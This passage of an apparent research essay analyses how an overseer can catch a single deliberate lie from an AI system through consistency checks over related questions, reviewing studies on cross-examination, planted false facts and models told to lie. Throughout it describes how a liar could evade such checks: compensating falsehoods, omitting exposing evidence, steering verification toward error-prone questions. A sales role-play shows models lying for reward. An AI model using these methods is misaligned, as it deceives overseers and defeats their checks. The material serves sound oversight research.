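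This method does not always find the worst region, but the region it finds never has a ratio of links to questions above √(2d(d − λ)), the earlier upper bound on expansion. The overseer can find smaller regions by dividing the pieces again. If the verified answers are already fixed, Guillory and Bilmes's procedure is more direct, because it finds the set with the lowest ratio among those that contain no verified answers.

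Both methods depend on the overseer's list of relations. A region can look weaker than it is if the overseer has overlooked some relations, and it can also look stronger, as the vault does to an owner who assumes the camera always shows the truth.

### Repairing weak regions

An overseer can repair a cluster by verifying an answer inside it or by finding more relations between its questions and those outside it. In the running example, verifying one answer in a well-connected cluster raises the minimum number of contradictions a lie can cause from 4 to 20, so repairing all 100 clusters takes 100 verified answers.

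Getting the same result with outgoing links takes 16 more links per cluster. Each link connects two clusters, so this requires 800 new links, spread so that no group of clusters remains weakly connected to the rest. The overseer still needs at least one verified answer somewhere. The table compares the two repairs, including what happens if the system lies about as much as it can in 50 of the clusters.

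| Repair | Fewest contradictions for one lie | Lying across 50 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| One verified answer elsewhere | 4 | about 100 or fewer |
| One verified answer in every cluster | 20 | at least 1,000 |
| 800 more links and one verified answer elsewhere | 20 | about 500 or fewer |

Verified answers protect better against large lies because they force the system to tell the truth somewhere in every cluster. Extra links are better when the overseer can complete only half of the repair. Adding 400 new relations could bring every cluster to 12 outgoing links, while 50 verified answers would fully repair only half of the clusters, and the system could lie in one of the others.

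The overseer cannot invent relations, because they have to be true, but it may find more by asking about things that two projects share. For example, if two projects rented the same machine and nobody else used it, their charges must add up to the provider's bill. A new question can also connect two clusters if it has a two-way relation with a question in each. If the system then lies about only one cluster, it breaks one of these two relations whether or not it lies about the new question.

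Verification can fail too. If each check has a 5% chance of confirming a false answer, one verified answer per cluster would leave about five of the 100 clusters without effective protection. Two independent checks per cluster would reduce the average to 0.25 clusters. But the errors may not be random. UK AISI warns that debaters might steer towards unusual questions that people often get wrong, even if people make few mistakes on ordinary ones. An overseer should therefore not let the system influence which answers to verify.

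Neither repair works where the overseer has nothing to verify and knows no relation to add. Both are missing for an intention that has not led to any action, and an overseer cannot use the relation between RSA-2048 and its factors without finding a factor. The vault's owner could check and compare footage from 50 more cameras, but the false account would still pass if the thief had fooled every camera. Opening the vault by hand would expose the false account, though possibly only after the thief had left with the diamond.

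## What has been measured on language models

Researchers have built sets of related questions for language models, checked the models' answers for consistency, and planted single false facts in models to see which other answers change. Most of these experiments study honest errors or lies the researchers asked for, so they provide only indirect evidence about a system that chooses to tell one lie.

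### How dense existing question graphs are

The collections that researchers have used are far sparser than the running example, where each question has 20 relations. The compact sets of facts in *Less but Sufficient*, a 2026 paper on checking stored facts for conflicts, are an extreme case. They contain about 15 to 19 facts selected to answer each human-written question. Each fact joins two things, such as a person and a spouse, and other facts can contradict it only if they form a second path between the same two things. Only 2.5% of the facts that joined two named things had such a path.

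If we treat each fact as a question, the other 97.5% have no relations of this kind. A second rule, that some facts such as a person's place of birth can have only one value, covers another 2.2%. Larger selections overlap more. When an existing tool picked 100 facts per question, 92.7% of its selections contained at least one fact with a second path, compared with 2.6% of the compact selections on the same benchmark.

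In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built a collection of questions about future events. They took base questions from prediction markets and news articles, then had a language model write new questions with a known relation to them. A new question might negate a base question, paraphrase it, or ask whether two events will both happen. They grouped the questions into *tuples*, each with two to four questions and one relation that the forecasts should satisfy within a tolerance. There are ten kinds of relation and 500 tuples of each kind.

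The 5,000 tuples have about 15,000 places for questions. New questions fill roughly 8,000 of them, and at most about 2,900 base questions fill the rest. If each new question belongs to only one tuple, the average degree is between 1.4 and 2 relations per question. Even if the tuples shared new questions wherever possible, the average would stay below three. A lone lie about a new question would typically break one relation, compared with 20 in the running example.

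Neither project set out to measure cuts or expansion, but some values follow from their designs. A fact with no relations has an empty cut, so a compact selection that contains one has an expansion of zero. How well larger groups of forecasting questions are connected depends on which base questions the tuples share, which others could work out from the data Paleka and colleagues released.

An older design links questions by implication. *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021) describes BeliefBank, a memory that stores a language model's yes-or-no answers and the strength of each one. The links are weighted rules such as "if this is a poodle, then it is a dog". A solver changes stored answers to reduce the total penalty for broken rules, and the system also asks the model some questions again with related answers in the prompt. In the paper's illustration,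 these steps together reduce four errors to one. In a later version, *BeliefBank* (2021), the researchers wrote the rules by hand.

Such a solver can make a liar's answers worse, as trusting the majority can, because the smallest repair may be to change an honest answer that conflicts with several false ones.

An overseer could also have language models draw the links between questions, but would first need to know how often the models draw them correctly. The 2025 benchmark on coherence graphs tests this.

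### Why small groups of claims can look consistent

*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) showed that checking every pair of claims can miss a contradiction. Suppose a report makes three claims about a file: exactly one of servers A and B holds it, exactly one of B and C holds it, and exactly one of C and A holds it. Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three.

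Checking larger groups of claims may not help. Suppose there are 30 claims that server 1 is in the same state as server 2, server 2 as server 3, and so on up to server 31, plus one claim that servers 1 and 31 are in different states. Any 30 of these 31 claims are consistent, so an overseer who leaves out even one finds no contradiction. Splitting the claims into parts and checking each part separately fails for the same reason.

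This problem arises when relations join many answers, or when the overseer has only a list of claims and has to discover how they are related. It doesn't arise in a question graph with only two-way relations, because every contradiction there involves two answers and a relation the overseer already knows.

He and colleagues address this by asking a language model whether a whole set of claims is consistent. If it isn't, the program splits the set in half. If one half is inconsistent alone, the search continues there. If both halves are consistent, the conflict must involve claims from each, so the program keeps one half as background while it searches the other. The search ends with a minimal conflict, a group of claims that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. The program then removes enough claims to break every conflict it has found.

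A judge that makes no mistakes needs on the order of k log N judgments to find a conflict of k claims among N. No method can do much better when k is small, because each yes-or-no judgment at best halves the remaining possibilities. Thirty claims form 435 pairs, so finding one conflicting pair takes at least nine judgments in the worst case. For 10,000 claims, that minimum is 26, far below the almost 50 million comparisons needed to check every pair.

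This seems to improve on the 15,000 random relation checks needed earlier to detect a single lie. But each judgment here can cover thousands of claims, so most of the checking happens within the judgments. In the experiments, the judges saw about 30 claims at a time.

He and colleagues built their test sets from two fact-checking benchmarks. The VitaminC sets, which draw on small edits to Wikipedia articles, had 28 claims on average and about four planted contradictions, each between two claims. The FEVER sets had about 34 claims and five conflicts. For comparison, the researchers also gave each model the whole set once and asked for the largest consistent part. The table shows the share of valid claims that each method kept.

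| Model | VitaminC, one request | VitaminC, search | FEVER, one request | FEVER, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 96% | 90% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57% | 97% | 98% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 99% | 82% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93% | 99.5% | 97.5% | 98% |

When asked once, the models often detected that something was wrong but rejected many unrelated claims. An overseer needs the search's precision to find a single lie.

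The scoring, however, gives full credit for removing either claim in a contradictory pair. If a lie conflicts with one honest answer, a program that deletes the honest answer scores as well as one that deletes the lie. The experiment therefore measures how well a model locates a contradiction, not whether it can tell which claim is false.

### Planted contradictions and natural errors

*Less but Sufficient* also tested its checker on planted contradictions. With hand-written rules about family relationships, the checker caught at least 99.8% of the contradictions and raised false alarms in at most 0.8% of cases. A version that learned from data which relationships usually occur together caught between 83% and 100%.

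Most of these planted contradictions came with a second path, because the team made them by adding a fact that conflicted with others already in the set. The detection rates therefore describe cases where a checker has something to compare. When the team instead planted a false fact in the underlying store before selecting the facts, the compact selection often included it without anything that contradicted it. The result was an undetected wrong answer for 97.9% of the affected questions on a benchmark of family stories, and for 41% and 43% on two others.

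This is close to the position of an overseer who sees only the evidence an AI chooses to present. The AI can leave out any facts in the store that would expose the lie.

The checker did little better than chance on errors that were already in the data. Given a random error and a random true fact, it would rate the error as more suspicious about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The team set the false-alarm rate to 1% over all consistent sets, but most of those had no second path, so the checker had nothing to flag. Among the consistent sets that did have a second path, it flagged 27%.

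The 52% figure is somewhat uncertain because two language models judged which facts were errors, with a third verdict where they disagreed. Even so, a high score on planted contradictions doesn't guarantee success on false statements that arise in other ways.

### Cross-examination and false answers that fit together

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct early test of questioning a model about its own claims. One language model made a factual claim, and another, the examiner, questioned it in several rounds, usually asking six or seven questions, and then decided whether the claim was true. The models were ChatGPT, GPT-3 and a small open model, all far weaker than current systems.

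When ChatGPT examined its own claims three times and took a majority vote, it caught 76% to 84% of the false ones, depending on the benchmark. Of the claims it rejected, 82% to 87% were false. Asking only "are you sure?" caught 18% to 36% of the false claims. GPT-3 missed noticeably more false claims when follow-up questions were left out.

Cohen and colleagues also tested false claims that they had told the models to write. ChatGPT rejected 87% to 99% of these, and GPT-3 rejected 76% to 99%. This is one of the closest tests to a lone lie, because the examiner's questions asked only about the claim and didn't tell the other model to defend it. But the examiner and the model it questioned were the same model, with the same knowledge. One of the false claims placed Fontenay in "the beautiful country of Antarctica", which an examiner could reject without finding any contradiction. The high rates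 may be due as much to the examiner's existing knowledge as to the questioning.

Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations by hand. The examined model had answered at least one follow-up question wrongly in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, but in only about half of the cases where the examiner caught one. They suggested that the model might hold many false beliefs that agree with each other, which would leave the examiner with no contradiction to find.

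In one example, a model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners. When asked again, it repeated this and added that three edges meet at each corner. An octahedron actually has six corners, with four edges meeting at each. The false answers are consistent with each other because they both describe a cube, which has eight corners with three edges at each.

Asking about the number of edges wouldn't have exposed the error, and even six more questions about corners and edges might not have. The false answer of eight corners with three edges each gives 12 edges, since each edge has two ends, and the true answer of six corners with four edges each also gives 12. The examiner would have had to ask about faces. In any solid of this kind, the corners minus the edges plus the faces equal two, so the false answers imply six faces. An octahedron has eight, as its name indicates, so the examiner could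 have caught the error if the model had answered that question correctly.

These were honest errors, and nothing suggests the model arranged them to avoid detection. A deliberate liar could look for such a combination, and an examiner with only six or seven questions can easily miss the one that would expose it.

### Honest answers that contradict each other

Honest models also contradict themselves. In a 2023 study of lying described below, researchers took questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly and asked them again with instructions to answer honestly. It got 9% wrong, partly because the wording had changed and partly because the researchers now let its answers vary randomly. In the examinations that Cohen and colleagues read, the model gave a wrong follow-up answer in about 14% of cases where its original claim was true.

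A system's honest errors are harder to deal with than the overseer's mistakes in judging relations, which the overseer can correct for by checking more relations per question. If a system honestly gets one answer wrong, that answer breaks its two-way relations just as a lone lie would. At an error rate of 9%, 10,000 questions would produce about 900 such answers. Checking more relations would help the overseer find all the wrong answers, but not tell which one was a lie.

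Among the forecasters Paleka and colleagues tested, the more consistent ones also tended to be more accurate, and for some relations the correlation was above 0.9. They also built a program that generated related questions and adjusted the forecasts to agree with one another. This made the forecasts more consistent on the kinds of relation the program used, but not on other kinds, and it didn't make them more accurate.

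An overseer who trains a system to pass consistency checks should therefore reserve some kinds of relation between questions for testing.

### How far a planted falsehood spreads

Researchers can test whether one false fact changes a model's answers to related questions by putting the fact into the model and asking about the fact's consequences. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false facts and an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They tried three methods: putting the false fact in the instructions the model reads before each conversation, editing the model's internal parameters directly, and training the model further on 40,000 invented documents that treated the fact as true.

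One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakery kitchens, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. None of the questions about consequences mentioned the false fact. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false temperature or the true one.

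The false fact spread to these answers when the researchers put it in the instructions or the training documents. Direct editing worked poorly, often changing one consequence of the fact but not the others. The training documents sometimes changed answers to distantly related questions. For example, false beliefs about gravity altered a model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

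Slocum and colleagues then had a second model argue with the first for four turns, pointing out contradictions that the false fact caused. Models that had learned the fact from documents usually defended it and often tried to persuade their opponent, while models that had only read it in their instructions often gave it up.

The models trained on documents seem to have come to believe the falsehood, so their false answers are errors rather than lies. In the other group, the models' internal activity distinguished the false fact from things they knew, which suggests they were going along with a claim they didn't believe. This is closer to an instructed lie. These models still gave false answers to related questions several steps away, so language models can produce compensating falsehoods without a list of which answers to change. Pointing out the contradictions was effective at getting them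 to abandon the false claim.

The design leaves some doubt about how complete the stories were. The judge skipped answers that didn't clearly fit either version, but vague answers are a natural way to protect a lie, as when the traveller in Yudkowsky's dialogue pleads confidentiality. The researchers also helped keep the stories consistent by writing several paragraphs about a world in which each false fact was true, because changing one fact leaves others unsettled. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, for instance, someone would have to decide whether a year on Earth stayed the same length.

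Facts that conflicted with basic knowledge were the hardest to plant. A model trained to believe a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could also identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This would be expected if facts with many relations are harder to falsify. But Slocum and colleagues grouped the facts by how plausible they were, not by how many relations they had, and a law of gravity is unusual in both respects.

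*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to combine the advantages of both methods by training a model to treat any facts in a marked part of its instructions as true. This worked better than giving the facts to an ordinary model. But the belief was still too weak to survive repeated challenges in conversation, and weaker than in models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

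*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a test of whether methods for editing one fact in a model also update the facts that depend on it. If an edit gives a person a new mother, for example, the model should also change its answer about the person's grandmother. Prominent methods often failed to make these changes.

A failed edit of this kind leaves one false answer among true ones that contradict it, much like a lone lie. Nothing forced the model to repair the contradictions, which supports the earlier argument that relations alone don't make a falsehood spread. The test covered only facts within two steps of the edited one, and the editor, not the model, introduced the falsehood.

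### Models told to lie

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied models that were instructed to lie. It counted a false answer as a lie only if the model answered the same question correctly under normal conditions. This rules out ignorance, though it doesn't show that the model chose to deceive anyone.

In one dialogue, the speaker claims that Madrid is the capital of France. Asked about the capital's famous sights, the speaker names the Prado Museum and the Royal Palace, and then denies that Montmartre is in the capital. The second and third answers are clear compensating lies, but the researchers wrote this dialogue themselves and put it in the prompt to show GPT-3.5 how to lie. In a similar dialogue, the speaker truthfully calls Berlin the capital of Germany, with the explanation that this question is unrelated to the first. Together, the dialogues prompt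 the model to lie about related questions and answer the rest truthfully.

In another of these dialogues, the speaker claims that 13 × 4 is 42 and later supports this with the claims that 42 is a multiple of 13 and that 42 divided by 13 is 4. But if the speaker also admits that 13 × 3 is 39, then adding another 13 gives 52, and the speaker must either accept a contradiction or falsify more arithmetic.

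Pacchiardi and colleagues measured how often models stood by their lies by asking 14 follow-up questions, such as "Are you sure about that?", after a lie. GPT-3.5 reaffirmed the lie more than 80% of the time, and more than 90% of the time when the prompt contained worked examples like the one about Madrid. They describe this behavior as unprompted, although seven of the direct instructions they list asked the model to stay consistent with its first answer.

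A version of GPT-3 trained on single false answers reaffirmed its lies 47% of the time, while a version whose training examples also included a follow-up question and a reassuring reply did so every time. A model's tendency to cover up may therefore depend heavily on whether its training rewarded covering up.

These follow-up questions test the simplest possible relation, between a claim and a statement that the claim is true. They don't show whether a model would also change its answers about other facts. The researchers also reset the conversation between follow-ups, so the model never had to make its follow-up answers agree with one another.

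The closest test of a single lie is a small experiment in the paper's appendix. The researchers tried 16 prompts that told GPT-3.5 to lie in answer to the first question and be truthful afterwards. Most failed because the model either kept lying or didn't lie at all. Two worked fairly well. With one, the model lied 90% of the time on the first question and 30% on the second. With the other, the figures were 70% and 0%. The latter prompt allowed false answers to related questions, to keep them consistent with the first lie, but the reported rates don't separate related questions from unrelated ones.

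A similar problem appeared when the researchers told the model to lie about only one topic, such as geography. It gave wrong answers to 72% of the questions on that topic and 27% of those on other topics. Some of the wrong answers on other topics came from overlap between topics and ordinary mistakes. The rest suggest that the model had picked up a general habit of lying, since a false answer about geography rarely requires one about television. This spread would make a liar easier to catch, but it comes from poor control and may disappear in models that follow instructions more precisely.

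Pacchiardi and colleagues also told the model that it could stop lying. It often then answered the original question truthfully, contradicting its earlier answer. It never admitted to having lied, but it could often give a reasonable explanation for the change.

In the paper's main method, which doesn't rely on logical relations, the researchers followed a possible lie with up to 48 fixed yes-or-no questions, many of them unrelated to it. Some questions were about lying in general, some about simple facts, and some were nonsense, such as whether blob fish can dance ballet. A small classifier then used the answers to estimate the probability that the model had lied.

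With the two prompts that produced mostly single lies, the factual questions alone gave no sign of the lie, and the classifier's average estimate was zero. With all 48 questions, the average was 58%, compared with zero for honest instructions. The method would be valuable for questions with few relations, because it doesn't need a link between the lie and anything the overseer can check. But the classifier may have been responding to the instruction to lie, which was still in the prompt. Its estimates also rose and fell with the model's tendency to lie in later answers, so it might miss a system that intends to lie only once.

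The same researchers also tested lying that was closer to uninstructed, using 26 role-playing scenarios. In one, the model was selling a phone with a poor battery and could earn a reward for persuading the customer to buy it. Models often claimed that the battery lasted a long time, although nobody had told them to lie. The researchers then used their fixed questions to detect the lie. Questions about the battery's capacity, charging times and customer complaints would instead have shown whether the model gave only one false answer or changed its other answers to match.
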